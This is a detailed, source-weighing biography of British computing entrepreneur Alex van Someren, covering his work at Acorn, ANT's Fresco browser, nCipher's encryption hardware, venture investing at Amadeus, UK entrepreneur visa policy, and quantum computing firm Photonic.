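# Alex van Someren: computing entrepreneur, investor and former UK Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security

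## Early work at Acorn and the founding of ANT

Alex van Someren (born February 1965) is a British computing entrepreneur, investor and former government adviser. He left school at 17 to work for Acorn Computers, the Cambridge firm that made the BBC Micro. He later co-founded ANT, which sold networking products and a web browser, and nCipher, which from 1996 made hardware for protecting encryption keys. The French group Thales bought nCipher in 2008. He was a managing partner at Amadeus Capital Partners, a venture capital firm, from 2010 to 2021, according to Paladin Capital Group's *Alex van Someren*. He then became the UK's Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, advising the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and the wider government, on science and technology. The government's biographical page, *Alex van Someren*, dates that post from July 2021 to March 2025. He is now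 a senior adviser at Paladin, an investment firm, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Alex van Someren*.

### Holiday jobs at Acorn

Van Someren got into Acorn by writing to the company after seeing an advertisement for its home computer, the Atom, in an electronics magazine. He told the story in *Me And My Partner*, an interview with him and his younger brother Nicko in the *Independent* (Thackray, 1999). Acorn replied that it had no job for him but that he could drop by the office, and he turned up on the first day of the school holidays. Hermann Hauser, Acorn's founder (and later a co-founder of Amadeus), asked whether he could write some programs for the new machine. Van Someren said he couldn't afford one, so Hauser sent him home with an Atom.

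The brothers spent that evening translating an old computer game called Star Trek into Acorn's version of the programming language BASIC. Nicko translated and Alex typed. They swapped the rights to the game for 16 kilobytes of memory. Van Someren later said a lawyer would have told them not to take less than £10,000. He gave his age at the time as 13 and the article gives the year as 1979, but he was born in February 1965 and was 14 for most of that year.

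Van Someren did more holiday work on software for the Atom and for Acorn's modular Eurocard systems, and then on the BBC Micro before its release. The BBC had chosen Acorn to build a computer to accompany a television series teaching the public about computing, and the machine came out at the end of 1981. British schools bought it in large numbers with government help, and it was the first computer that many people who grew up in the 1980s programmed. It also led indirectly to Acorn designing its own processor, the ARM. According to Archives of IT, Steve Furber, who had helped develop the BBC Micro, was looking for a chip for its successor and found deep flaws in the microprocessors then on sale.

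Van Someren's job was to help debug the pre-production machine's BASIC interpreter, which carried out a user's program statement by statement, and its operating system, which handled the keyboard, screen and storage. Acorn put both into read-only memory chips, so correcting an error after a machine left the factory meant opening the case and swapping the chip. The brothers were rewarded partly in kind, and Nicko recalled that they usually got their pick of the office's technical books.

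The extent of van Someren's contribution to the BBC Micro is unclear. In Technology Magazine's *Alex von Someren* (2017), which misspelt his name, he described himself as "extensively involved" in the project, while the government biography says only that he "participated" in developing it and the Acorn Electron, a cheaper version that Acorn launched in 1983 to compete with the Sinclair Spectrum. Both descriptions fit his role as a young tester and engineer on a team that other people led, and neither identifies him as one of the machine's designers.

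Acorn offered him a permanent job while he was still at school. He told Thackray he was so keen that he "flunked" his A-levels, the English university entrance exams. He left school in 1982 and worked full-time for Acorn for about two years. His work included teaching new service engineers the hardware's layout and quirks. According to Nicko, he left school with some of the most influential names in British computing in his address book.

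He then moved to London as a freelance consultant. The Wall Street Transcript's *Alex Van Someren* (2000) lists Acorn, Redwood Publishing and the teleprompter maker Autocue among his clients. Van Someren helped Autocue build its first all-digital teleprompter, which used a modified BBC Master, the successor to the BBC Micro, instead of a scroll of paper. Nicko worked for him during a gap year before going to Cambridge to read computer science. Van Someren also wrote articles for Acorn magazines and, from the age of 19 or 20, a series of commissioned books.

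### A faster processor for the Archimedes

The brothers ran their first business together within their father Laurie van Someren's company, Aleph One, which sold biofeedback equipment (instruments that show people readings from their own bodies) from the village of Bottisham, near Cambridge. Both had grown up around the company. Nicko remembered earning tuppence for sticking labels on envelopes, and the family answering the phone with "Aleph One" at ten at night. Chinwag's *From Little Acorns* (2010), a notice for a lecture that van Someren gave in Edinburgh, says the brothers began selling hardware add-ons for Acorn machines within Aleph One in 1986. This was practical because their father already had a machine for taking card payments.

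Their opportunity came in 1989 with a new chip, the ARM3. Acorn's main computer was by then the Archimedes, whose ARM2 processor ran at 8 megahertz. The ARM3 ran at up to 25 megahertz and had a 4-kilobyte on-chip cache, according to the University of Maryland's *HISTORY OF THE DEVELOPMENT*.

The ARM3's cache mattered as much as its clock speed. The memory in an Archimedes could not deliver instructions much faster than an ARM2 already fetched them, so a quicker chip without a cache would have spent most of its time waiting. A cache is a small, fast store on the processor itself that keeps copies of recently used instructions and data. Programs spend much of their time repeating short loops, so after the first pass the ARM3 could fetch most of what it needed from the cache and run at full speed. The owner kept the same computer, memory and software.

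Aleph One's early board ran at 20 megahertz. Chris's Acorns' *Aleph1 20MHz ARM3*, part of an online catalogue of Acorn hardware, reports an estimate from the magazine *Risc User* that it was between 2.5 and 5 times faster than an ARM2. Van Someren's figure of five times matches the top of that range. The low end is the ratio of the two clock speeds. Larger gains were possible partly because an ARM2 had to share the memory with the circuits that drew the screen, while a program running from the ARM3's cache mostly did not need that memory. Later boards ran at 25 megahertz, according to Chris's Acorns' *Aleph1 25MHz ARM3*.

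According to Aleph One's *ARM3 Upgrade*, fitting the new board involved taking the lid and front panel off the computer, unscrewing the disk drive, pulling the square 84-pin ARM2 out of its socket with a special tool and pushing the board in until it clicked. Older machines needed a new memory controller first, and on the A440 that meant cutting out a transistor and soldering in a resistor. Once the machine was back together, an icon on the screen switched the cache on or off, with a hare for on and a tortoise for off.

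Copies of data held in a cache can go out of date. To avoid this, according to the same leaflet, the board's control software divided the computer's memory map into 2-megabyte blocks and marked whether the processor could keep copies from each one. The processor could not keep copies from addresses belonging to input and output devices, because their contents can change without the processor doing anything. When the operating system wrote to the memory controller to rearrange memory, the processor cleared the entire cache.

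Van Someren called the venture "guerrilla tactics". He and Nicko went straight to the chip's manufacturers to sell an upgrade before Acorn could develop one. They charged £600 for it, which he remembered as a massive sum at the time. The upgrade also took sales from another Archimedes add-on, a floating-point coprocessor that sped up arithmetic with fractions. The coprocessor worked only alongside an ARM2, so Acorn owners had to choose between the two, and according to Chris's Acorns, most chose the ARM3. Aleph One later sold cards carrying an Intel-type processor that let Acorn users run PC programs and, eventually, open Windows in a window on the Acorn desktop.

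Carol Atack wrote the manuals for Aleph One's expansion boards, and she and van Someren co-wrote *The ARM RISC Chip: A Programmer's Guide*, which Addison-Wesley published in 1993. A RISC ("reduced instruction set computer") chip has a small set of simple instructions and carries each one out quickly. In a comment on *Alex van Someren - Acorn World Talk*, an online notice of his 2019 talk at the Centre for Computing History, one owner of the book praised its historical introduction and called the rest "essentially an assembly reference manual", meaning a guide to programming the chip in its own instructions.

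That notice calls it the first book on the ARM architecture, and the Edinburgh notice says much the same. Both were publicity for van Someren's own talks, so the claim may well have started with him. The citation for his 2022 fellowship, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Alexander Van Someren FREng*, credits him only with "pioneering documentation" of the chips. The book was well timed, because ARM had become a separate company in 1990 and was licensing its designs to other manufacturers, whose engineers had no reason to know Acorn's machines. The 2019 notice also mentions a pirated Japanese edition.

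### ANT and the Fresco browser

The next product was the Ethernet card, a circuit board that connects a computer to a local network. The van Someren brothers and two friends founded ANT to make and sell the cards for Acorn machines.

ANT dates from 1993, although some accounts give earlier years. Companies House's *Company Overview for ESPIAL LIMITED (02822565)*, which covers the firm under its present name, gives its incorporation date as 28 May 1993. The two oldest descriptions agree. ANT Ltd's 1996 press release, *ANT software puts the Web on TV*, says "established in 1993", and the Wall Street Transcript's profile from 2000 has van Someren running ANT from 1993 and working as a consultant before that. Van Someren's own 2017 article, the Edinburgh notice and the Centre for Science and Policy give 1990, while other accounts give 1992. These earlier years may refer to a time when the founders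 were already selling network products without a company of their own, though none of these accounts says so.

ANT was soon writing a good deal of software for use with its network cards. Its OmniClient program let Acorn computers share files with Windows PCs. In October 1995 the company launched the ANT Internet Suite, which included an email and news reader, tools for transferring files and logging in to remote machines, and a web browser called Fresco. Nicko wrote the first version of Fresco. Alex was managing director, and the Academy's citation credits him with leading development of the whole suite. Atack ran the company's communications.

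ANT changed from mainly a hardware company into a software company by taking Fresco beyond the desktop computer. A group of firms led by Acorn Online Media was running an interactive television trial in Cambridge, in which households could watch video on demand through a set-top box. ANT and Acorn Online Media adapted Fresco for use with a remote control, and in April 1996 ANT announced that people in the trial could access the web on their televisions.

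Oracle, the American database company, had meanwhile commissioned Acorn to specify a "network computer", a cheap machine that would depend on a network for almost everything. The Centre for Computing History's *Acorn NetStation NC Pre-Production* dates the machine's launch to August 1996. According to Chris's Acorns' *Acorn NetStation*, the design had no storage apart from a smartcard, and its purpose was to run a web browser, with applications inside the browser window. Choosing a browser therefore meant choosing most of the software. Cormie, Love and Middleton (1996) write in *NC Browser Software Functional Specification*, a confidential Acorn document, that the browser was derived from the set-top-box version of Fresco, and that Acorn picked it because work was already under way to adapt it for televisions and infrared handsets.

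Adapting the browser for television required many changes. It now filled the whole screen, reduced the flicker that fine detail causes on a television, and had fewer, larger buttons. The arrow keys on a handset moved the highlight from link to link. Acorn also replaced the part of Fresco that interpreted web pages, which was based on free code from the web's standards body and coped badly with incorrectly written pages. Acorn connected the new part to ANT's existing code, so the browser it shipped was partly its own work. Van Someren wrote in a 2017 article that ANT also licensed browser software to Oracle.

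This work led the brothers to their next company. Alex told Thackray that Nicko thought of developing encryption products while working with browsers and set-top boxes, because good cryptography was hard to get in Europe and existing systems were extremely slow. In 1996 Alex handed the running of ANT to new managers, and the brothers founded nCipher. Alex stayed on ANT's board until 2000.

ANT's flotation, the first sale of its shares on a public stock exchange, therefore took place well after his time in charge. The Academy says in its citation that he co-founded ANT and nCipher and "led" them to flotation and sale, but for ANT that is wrong, or at least very loosely put. Simon Woodward was the chief executive who took it to market. ANT joined AIM, London's market for smaller companies, on 16 March 2005. Reece (2005) reported the next day, in *ANT toasts successful debut on AIM*, that it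 had placed 8.9 million shares at 126p and raised £11.2 million. The price valued the company at £30.6 million. By the end of the first day the shares stood at 187.5p, valuing the company at £46 million.

Investors were investing in internet protocol television (IPTV), which delivers programmes over internet connections and needs software in every set-top box to display menus and pages. According to informitv's *ANT goes public on the strength of IPTV* (2005), ANT's browsers, Fresco and the newer Galio, were in almost half a million IPTV boxes. Its customers included the manufacturers Samsung, Pace and Thomson, and the operators using its software included France Telecom and Softbank in Japan.

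In February 2013 the Canadian television software company Espial (2013) announced that it had bought all of ANT for 20.5p a share, or about £5 million. Dividing ANT's valuation by its share price gives roughly 24 million shares at both the flotation and the sale, so the company's value fell because its share price did. Anyone who bought at the flotation and held until the sale lost about 84 per cent, excluding dividends.

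## nCipher: hardware for protecting encryption keys

nCipher's first product dealt with a problem of speed. When the van Someren brothers founded the company in 1996, shops and banks were starting to trade on the web using SSL (Secure Sockets Layer), a protocol from the browser maker Netscape that encrypted traffic between browsers and websites. Its successor, TLS, does the same job today. SSL kept card numbers secret on their way across the internet, but each new connection took so much arithmetic that a busy site could slow to a crawl.

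### Why SSL was slow

An SSL connection of the period usually began with these steps, known together as the handshake:

1. The browser sends the server a random number and a list of the encryption methods it supports.
2. The server picks a method and replies with a random number of its own and a certificate. The certificate contains the server's public key, which anyone may know, and the signature of a company vouching that the key belongs to that website.
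3. The browser checks the certificate, generates a secret number, encrypts it with the public key and sends it.
4. The server decrypts the secret with its private key, the secret number that matches the public one. An impostor with a copy of the certificate but no private key would get stuck here.
5. Browser and server each calculate the same session keys from the secret and the two random numbers, and use them to encrypt everything that follows.

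Encrypting pages with the session keys was fairly quick, but the server's use of its private key was slow. Most sites used a method called RSA, in which the public key consists of a very large number *n* (the product of two secret primes) and a small number *e*. The browser encrypts the secret *m* by calculating *c* = *m*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *n*, where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The server recovers *m* by calculating *m* = *c*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *n*, where *d* is the private key.

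With a 1024-bit key, *n* has more than 300 digits and *d* is about as long. The usual value of *e* is 65,537, so the browser needs only 17 multiplications. The server needs about 1,500, because it does one squaring for each bit of *d* and a further multiplication for roughly half of them. A server that keeps the two primes can work with numbers half as long, which cuts its work to about a quarter, but that is still more than twenty times the browser's work. The server also has to repeat the calculation for every new visitor, while each browser does its part only once.

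Old timing notes for an SSL code library, preserved in the code archive of Google's Flutter software project, show how much time handshakes took. With a 1024-bit key, 1,000 transfers of 100 kilobytes took 110 seconds when every transfer began with a full handshake and 59 seconds when all but the first reused an earlier one, so each full handshake added about a twentieth of a second. Linux Today's *E-Biz Bucks Lost Under SSL Strain* reports a finding by the research company Networkshop that a typical Pentium server handled about 322 ordinary connections a second but only 24 with SSL.

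nCipher's first product, the nFast, was a cryptographic accelerator, meaning hardware that takes over the heavy arithmetic of encryption from a server's main processor. The trade news site Tech Monitor described it at its launch as a box the size of a disk drive, containing custom chips and StrongARM processors (a faster descendant of the chips in Acorn's computers). nCipher's software picked out the server's requests for encryption and sent them to the box. Prices ran from £1,900 for a model that did 75 private-key calculations a second to £9,375 for one that did 300, and a server could use up to seven boxes at once.

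nCipher also benefited from being British. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption, and C2Net Software (1997), a Californian company that sold a secure web server program, pointed out that it could offer the nFast to customers worldwide because nCipher made it outside the US. In January 2000 the US relaxed its rules, the American cryptographer Schneier (2000) reported in *Crypto-Gram*, and this advantage shrank.

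By 2001 nCipher was advertising a newer model, the nForce. The company said that a server that might manage fewer than 20 new SSL connections a second on its own could manage up to 400 with one nForce. Suppose an advertisement brings an online shop 60 new customers a second. A server that can open 20 connections a second falls behind by 40 customers every second. After ten seconds 400 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 20 seconds before the first page starts to load. With an nForce no queue forms, provided the server can produce the pages fast enough.

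The figure of 400 was a best case. Network Computing warned buyers that manufacturers rated accelerators on 1 kilobyte of data, when real pages were almost always bigger. In *Secure peripheral cards*, a mailing-list exchange from 2002, a critic complained that nCipher didn't give the key length behind its figure. An ordinary 633-megahertz Pentium III could by then do 50 RSA calculations a second with a 1024-bit key, or 265 with a weaker 512-bit key, so a card rated on short keys would hardly have been worth buying. The figure probably did refer to 1024-bit keys, since nCipher's *nFast Cryptographic accelerators security policy* defines the earlier models' speeds that way. But the critic was right that ordinary processors were catching up. Nicko van Someren replied that the company did now focus on managing keys.

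### Stolen keys

An accelerator alone did not protect the private key, which a web server normally held in its memory. Alex van Someren told Blaine Greteman, who profiled the company for *Time* in 2003, that standard encryption was like an "armor-plated pipe" between two places. Card details were safe in the pipe, but an intruder could take the key from the server at the end. A thief with the key could impersonate the website. He could also decrypt traffic recorded months earlier, because every handshake contained a secret that the key would unlock.

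In *Playing 'Hide and Seek' with Stored Keys* (1999), Adi Shamir, one of the three inventors of RSA, and Nicko van Someren showed that a program can find a 1024-bit key among hundreds of megabytes of other data, even though the key takes up only 128 bytes. Keys can be found because they look more random than nearly everything else in a computer. English text uses only a small part of the 256 values that a byte can take, and repeats them. A stretch of 64 characters typically contains about 20 different ones, while 64 random bytes contain about 57 different values on average. A program can scan the memory, count the different values in each stretch and flag the stretches that look random.

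Compressed pictures also look random, so this kind of search produces false alarms. The thief can easily rule them out by testing whether each candidate divides *n* exactly, because the website publishes *n* and a server using the RSA shortcut keeps the two primes in memory.

In January 2000 nCipher publicised a working version of the attack, which used a malicious program running on the web server, and released the tool. Schneier dismissed it as a "publicity attack" by a company that sold a remedy. It was obvious, he wrote, that private keys had to be on the server and that anyone who broke in could steal them. nCipher admitted in its press release that it knew of no real thefts, and publishing the tool made sites easier to attack.

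Schneier was right about the marketing and had a good case on the tool. But his complaint that everybody already knew about the danger did not make it any smaller. In 2014 the Heartbleed bug let outsiders read parts of many servers' memory, and researchers extracted private keys by searching it for numbers that divided *n*.

nCipher's remedy was the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores private keys and uses them internally, so that they never appear in the server's ordinary memory. During a handshake the server passes the encrypted secret to the module, which decrypts it and hands back the result. nCipher dipped its hardware in epoxy resin so that nobody could open it without leaving damage, according to Goodway (2000), in *Net security leader nCipher heads for float*. Administrators identified themselves with smart cards, and a company could divide the authority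 to manage keys among several people. This mattered because outsiders were only part of the threat. In Help Net Security's *Interview with Dr. Nicko van Someren, CTO of nCipher*, Nicko said that security chiefs should worry less about someone cracking a key by brute computing power than about a rogue employee taking an unprotected one.

A module protects the key and little else. Once the module has returned the decrypted secret, the server holds the session keys and customers' card numbers in its memory, where an intruder can read them. An intruder who controls the server can also send the module messages to decrypt for as long as the break-in lasts, although he can't extract the key. To address the first of these weaknesses, nCipher (2003) announced CodeSafe SSL, which ended the encrypted connection inside the module. Sensitive data such as PINs and passwords could then be processed there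 or encrypted again before leaving.

### Building the company

The brothers divided the work much as they had at Acorn and ANT. Nicko told Thackray that Alex was good at strategy, organising people, sales and negotiation, while he himself was "deeply technical". He said investors saw that they were getting "two brains for the price of one".

Celtic House, a Canadian venture capital firm (one that invests in young companies in return for part-ownership), had told Nicko to come back if he had any great ideas. The brothers went to a data security conference in San Francisco to see what other companies were selling. They found plenty of toolkits for writing encryption software, but websites still needed something to make it run faster. Celtic House put in £1 million. Terry Matthews, the Welsh-born founder of the network equipment maker Newbridge Networks, was behind Celtic House, which is presumably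 why Tech Monitor named Newbridge as a backer and C2Net called nCipher a Newbridge affiliate. nCipher had raised £2.5 million by the end of its second funding round and £14 million by its flotation, according to the biography *Alex van Someren* on the investor site Trusted Insight.

By September 1999 the company had 50 staff and offices in Boston, New York and San Mateo, California. Van Someren told Thackray that he wanted the company to be a fun place to work. "I have no time for hierarchy," he said, adding that he tried to make his secretary tea as often as she made it for him. He thought it was a myth that people in start-ups had to work themselves to death, and preferred to hire staff who were clever enough to finish early. But Nicko called him a workaholic, and Alex admitted to phoning his brother at unreasonable hours.

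Sales grew quickly, from £4.7 million in the whole of 1999 to £5.5 million in the first half of 2000 (Financial Times, *Deutsche Bank to advise NCipher*, 2000). The main product cost between £3,000 and £10,000, and more than half of the price was margin. The first customers were online stockbrokers, and by the autumn of 2000 nCipher was also selling to Barclays, Abbey National, the US Navy and Microsoft's Hotmail. The company was still losing money and did not expect a profit until 2002.

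### Flotation and the fall in technology shares

nCipher floated on the London Stock Exchange in October 2000 with van Someren as chief executive. The Royal Academy of Engineering is therefore right to credit him with leading nCipher to flotation. Greteman called it one of the last flotations of the boom. Technology shares had been falling since the spring, but investors were still paying a lot for internet security. An earlier round of venture funding had valued nCipher at £62 million, and Goodway reported in September that the company expected a value of about £250 million.

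The final valuation was £350 million according to the Trusted Insight biography and around £450 million according to press coverage of the flotation. The difference is about the amount nCipher raised, so the lower figure probably values the company before the new money came in and the higher one includes it, though no source states this. Greteman's figure of $663 million doesn't settle the question, because it converts to about £457 million at the October 2000 exchange rate and about £400 million at the rate in mid-2003, when he was writing. Before the flotation, the founders together owned 12 per cent of the company, a stake worth £42 million on paper at the lower valuation.

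Sources also disagree, to a lesser extent, about the sum raised. Shearlock (2004), in *Company Spotlight*, gives £99 million, and a 2003 news report that Hettinga copied to a cryptography mailing list gives £104 million. The costs of the flotation may account for the difference.

nCipher had meant to spend the money on buying other companies, and mostly didn't. Demand weakened after the crash, and in the third quarter of 2002 sales were £2.8 million, 6.9 per cent lower than a year before. The company cut its staff from 156 to 135 and closed two American offices. These figures come from *NCipher to return £65 million cash to shareholders*, a trade report that Hettinga (2002) also forwarded. It announced that nCipher would hand back most of what it had raised, and the company did so early in 2003.

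Van Someren gave two slightly different explanations for the decision. In 2002 he said that the valuations of possible acquisitions had "changed significantly" since the flotation, leaving nCipher with more cash than its strategy required. In 2004 he told Tech Monitor that nCipher had refused to pay 2002 prices, and that the same targets would now cost a tenth as much. The two accounts are consistent if prices were already falling in 2002 but had further to fall. Tech Monitor gave a simpler reason, which was that the stock market valued nCipher at well below the $160 million it held in cash, so shareholders were better off with the money in their own hands.

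The company that remained was small but no longer in danger. Its operating loss fell from £7.7 million in 2002 to £2.5 million in 2003. Shearlock noted in August 2004 that nCipher was worth £43 million on the stock market and had £40 million in the bank, so investors valued the business itself at £3 million. He thought this odd for a company he called the world leader in its field, with customers that included Bacs, which processes British bank payments. nCipher estimated that it had about 10 per cent of a $200 million market for cryptographic hardware. Van Someren hoped for growth from payShield, a module for checking online card payments, and in the longer run from a $10 chip that would do the work of nCipher's $10,000 unit.

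### Sale to Thales and transfer to Entrust

nCipher made a pre-tax profit of £3.4 million in 2007 on revenue of £24.2 million, after losing £4.7 million on £21.1 million the year before, according to The Register's *Thales swoops on nCipher for hardware encryption goodness* (2008). Nicko left the board at the end of 2007 after more than 11 years as chief technology officer, as Thomson Financial's *nCipher says co-founder Nicko van Someren steps down from board* (2007) reported.

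In April 2008 nCipher announced that it was in talks with a possible buyer. The buyer was the defence electronics group Thales, which already owned a competing encryption business and wanted nCipher's technology more than its brand. In July Thales offered 300p a share, or £50.7 million in all. This was double the closing price of 150p on 9 July, according to Tech Monitor, and nCipher's board recommended the offer. The Office of Fair Trading examined the effect on competition and published its decision on 23 September (*Thales UK Ltd / nCipher plc*, 2008). Thales (2008) announced that the sale took effect on 10 October.

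Anyone who had bought at the flotation did badly. Shareholders received about £65 million in 2003 and £50.7 million in 2008, together roughly a quarter of the £450 million valuation (ignoring any shares issued in between). ANT's flotation investors did somewhat worse. nCipher's venture investors had paid much less for their shares, and most of the loss came from the price the market put on the company in October 2000, before it had made a profit.

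The business did well under Thales, which put the unit's 2018 revenue at more than €100 million, with over 300 employees. That is around three times nCipher's sales in its last full year of independence, although some of the increase may have come from products that Thales already made before 2008. nCipher became an independent company again only because Thales wanted to buy Gemalto, a Dutch digital security group that was the other big supplier of hardware security modules. The European Union made the sale of nCipher a condition of that purchase, according to SecurityWeek's *Crypto Hardware Maker nCipher Re-Emerges From Thales After 20 Years* (Thales had in fact owned it for about ten). nCipher began trading separately in January 2019. Entrust Datacard, an American identity and payment card company now called Entrust, completed its purchase of nCipher that June (Security Today, *Entrust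 Datacard completes purchase of market-leading general-purpose hardware security business*, 2019).

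## Investing at Amadeus, and advisory work since leaving government

In 2008, the year Thales bought nCipher, van Someren began advising the Global Entrepreneur Programme. UK Trade & Investment, the government's trade promotion body, ran the programme to persuade foreign entrepreneurs to base their companies in Britain. It relied on business people it called Dealmakers, who, like van Someren, already knew how to raise capital and close a deal. One Dealmaker, a barrister who had founded a hedge fund business, described the work in Civil Service Quarterly's *The entrepreneur hunters* (2014). Van Someren worked with business incubators and mentored young technology companies in Europe and the United States, according to Amadeus Capital Partners' *Amadeus Recruits Serial IT Entrepreneur for Seed Investment* (2010).

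### The entrepreneur visa

During this period he also joined talks with the government about visas. Britain already had a visa for entrepreneurs, but applicants normally needed £200,000 to invest, which ruled out most people who had a good idea but no money.

The Home Office's *Government rolls out the red carpet for entrepeneurs and investors* set out new rules in March 2011. The £200,000 threshold stayed, but the founder of a "high potential" business could now qualify with £50,000 from an approved backer, such as a venture capital firm or a competition for start-ups. A new visit visa let founders come to Britain to look for that money and then switch to the full visa without leaving. Founders whose companies created ten jobs or turned over £5 million within three years could settle permanently after three years instead of five.

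Van Someren led the discussions alongside Neil Davidson of the software company Red Gate, and Jon Bradford and Reshma Sohoni, who represented the start-up programmes Springboard and Seedcamp, according to Amadeus Capital Partners' *Business Incubators and Venture Capital Firms Welcome UK Government's Announcement on Visas* (2011). The talks had begun under the previous Labour government. This is the group's own account, and the Home Office announcement mentions none of the four, so it is safer to credit van Someren with helping to shape the visa than with designing it.

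By the time of the announcement he was working for Amadeus, and venture capital firms were among those that would benefit. The press release said they would have "the effective power to support entry" of founders they wanted to finance. Van Someren said the aim was to "enhance the entrepreneurial gene pool in the UK". There was a decent argument for giving investors this power, because an investor who stands to lose £50,000 has a reason to choose carefully and is probably a better judge of a start-up than an immigration officer looking at a bank statement. But it also gave private firms a say in who could move to Britain, and some of the people who had argued for the change worked for firms that would benefit from it.

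The trade department's programme later became part of the visa system. *Entrepreneurs setting up in the UK*, a guide since withdrawn by the Department for International Trade, explained how to get an endorsement for the visa through the programme. The entrepreneur visa closed to new applicants on 29 March 2019, according to the Home Office's *Guidance on application for UK visa as Tier 1 (Entrepreneur)*, and was replaced by Start-up and Innovator visas. The law firm Kingsley Napley covered the change under the headline *It's official: The UK is closed for new business* (2019). Both new visas still relied on outside judges, as applicants needed the backing of an approved body.

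### What the job at Amadeus involved

Van Someren joined Amadeus in October 2010. Hermann Hauser, who had sent him home with an Acorn Atom three decades earlier, had founded the firm with Anne Glover. Van Someren started as a partner in one fund, the Amadeus & Angels Seed Fund, although later biographies tend to call him a managing partner from the start. He went on to manage the firm's seed funds and then its early-stage funds.

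A venture fund pools money from pension funds, wealthy individuals and other investors, usually for about ten years. The investors make money when a company the fund has shares in is sold or lists on a stock exchange. A seed fund invests near the beginning, when a company may have a prototype but no customers. An early-stage fund also backs companies slightly further on that need more money to hire staff and start selling.

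The seed fund was small, at £10 million, and had invested £5 million in six companies, including the chip designer XMOS, before van Someren arrived. He told Amadeus Capital Partners that it was an exciting time for this kind of investing because "smaller sums of money than ever before" could build a large business.

Such a fund's managers decide which companies to back, what price to pay, how much to keep for later rounds and when to sell. At Amadeus, the founders sit on the funds' investment committee, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Amadeus Capital Partners*, so a partner who wants to back a company still has to persuade the committee.

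Most of a venture fund's return usually comes from very few companies. Suppose a £10 million fund puts £1 million into each of ten start-ups and hopes to triple its investors' money. If six fail and three only return what the fund paid, the tenth has to bring in £27 million. If the fund's £1 million bought 20 per cent of that company, and the company later sold new shares twice, each time amounting to a fifth of the enlarged business, the fund's stake would shrink to 12.8 per cent. The company would then have to sell for about £211 million, before counting the managers' fees. A fund can protect its stake by buying some of the new shares, but the money it keeps back for this can't go into other start-ups.

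Van Someren was a director or observer at the seed fund's companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Alex van Someren*. Board seats matter because an investor with a minority stake can't tell a company what to do. A director votes on the budget, on new funding and on hiring or dismissing the chief executive. An observer sees the same papers and can speak but not vote. A director's position can be awkward, because a British director owes a legal duty to the company and not to the fund that nominated him. A fund nearing the end of its ten years may want a quick sale when the company would do better to wait.

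Amadeus presented its new partner as someone who had experienced venture investment as a founder. In its announcement, it credited him with an "over 20x return" for nCipher's investors, which can only mean the venture investors, and probably only some of them. They owned only part of the company, which at the lower flotation valuation was worth 25 times what they had put in. The earliest backers could well have made more than 20 times their money if they sold near the flotation price.

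His own results as an investor are harder to judge. The Royal Academy of Engineering credits him with managing "the growth of several investment portfolios" but gives no returns. Innovate UK Business Connect reports that Amadeus as a whole has invested more than $1 billion in over 190 companies and has had 90 exits, 17 of them flotations. An exit means only that a fund has got out of an investment, sometimes at a loss. These totals also cover about 25 years and the work of many partners.

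### Photonic and quantum computing

Van Someren's interests moved over the decade towards deep technology, investors' term for products based on new science or engineering. According to the Infosecurity profile, he was looking for companies in big data, cloud computing, the "internet of things", security and health. A later profile for the technology conference DLD, *Alex van Someren*, adds artificial intelligence and optical and quantum technologies.

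The clearest example of an investment he led is Photonic, a quantum computing company in Vancouver. He led Amadeus's first investment in the company and sat briefly on its board in 2021, according to Photonic Inc. (2026). He has called the investment "significant" without giving the sum. His board term was presumably short because he entered government that July.

A quantum computer uses qubits, which, unlike ordinary bits, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. This allows much faster ways of solving some problems, including finding the two secret primes behind an RSA key. A large enough quantum computer would therefore break the encryption on which nCipher built its first products.

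The difficulty is making enough qubits that work reliably together. Photonic's qubits are spins, a magnetic property of particles, in silicon chips, and the company plans to link many chips with light instead of putting every qubit on one. In outline, a qubit on each of two chips emits a photon, a particle of light, and the two photons meet at a set of detectors. Certain readings mean that the qubits are now entangled, so their states are connected even though they are on separate chips. The chips can then share a calculation. Van Someren has pointed out that factories can already make silicon chips, and that the photons have the wavelengths telecoms networks use, which makes them easy to switch from one route to another.

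Photonic is still private, so it is too early to say what Amadeus's investment will return. Others have continued to invest, and in February 2026 van Someren said the company had raised almost $300 million in total.

### CyLon and mentoring

In 2015 van Someren also helped to start Cyber London, or CyLon, an accelerator for cybersecurity companies, with Grace Cassy, Jonathan Luff and Poppy Wood. An accelerator takes in a group of very young companies for a few months, gives them advice and introductions, and usually finishes by presenting them to investors. In *Founding CyLon* (2017) he wrote that there was "very little support" designed for people starting security businesses.

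The likely customers of security start-ups, such as banks and government departments, are reluctant to trust an unknown supplier with their defences, and a founder can't easily get a first reference without a first customer. Van Someren had sold security hardware to banks himself and now worked for an investor, so he could help with both sales and funding. He described CyLon as Europe's first cybersecurity accelerator. Infosecurity Magazine's profile makes the same claim, but such profiles usually rely on information from their subjects.

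He also advised charities and social enterprises through Expert Impact, which matches them with experienced business people. Expert Impact's *Alex van Someren* includes comments from seven of the organisations he met, including Doctors of the World and SpeakSet, which connected health workers to patients through their televisions. Deven Ghelani of Policy in Practice, whose software explains the benefits system, said van Someren made five recommendations in an hour, which Ghelani now expected to carry out in an afternoon rather than over the next three to six months. Another founder said he had accurately identified weaknesses holding back growth. Expert Impact was using these comments to attract people to its sessions, so it had no reason to include negative ones, but they give some idea of how he worked.

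### The conversation about deepfakes

Van Someren's best-known public appearance on AI as an investor was a conversation at DLD with Giorgio Patrini, the founder of Deeptrace. Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company later renamed Sensity, monitored and detected deepfake videos. Deepfakes are images, video or sound made or altered with machine learning, typically to show a real person doing or saying something they didn't. Patrini had a doctorate in machine learning and had done research at the University of Amsterdam, according to DLD's *Hunting deepfakes with AI*.

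The conversation covered the misuse of AI to make deepfakes, and how the supply of pictures online had made it possible to manipulate video. DLD attributes these points to both men jointly in its summary. Patrini was the specialist and had a detection service to sell, so the summary is not reliable evidence of van Someren's own views. It does show that he was discussing the malicious use of AI in public before he became a government adviser.

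### Work since March 2025

Van Someren went back to Photonic after leaving government. The company announced on 24 June 2025, about three months after his post ended, that he had become a strategic adviser. The announcement quoted him as saying that Photonic's technology would address problems facing "both industry and government" (Photonic Inc., 2025).

In February 2026 he became executive chair of Photonic Inc., which also called him an "independent director". The combination is slightly odd, because an executive chair normally helps run the company, while an independent director is supposed to keep some distance from the people who do. Photonic may have meant only that he no longer represents an investor. Hauser, the co-founder of Amadeus, was already on the board.

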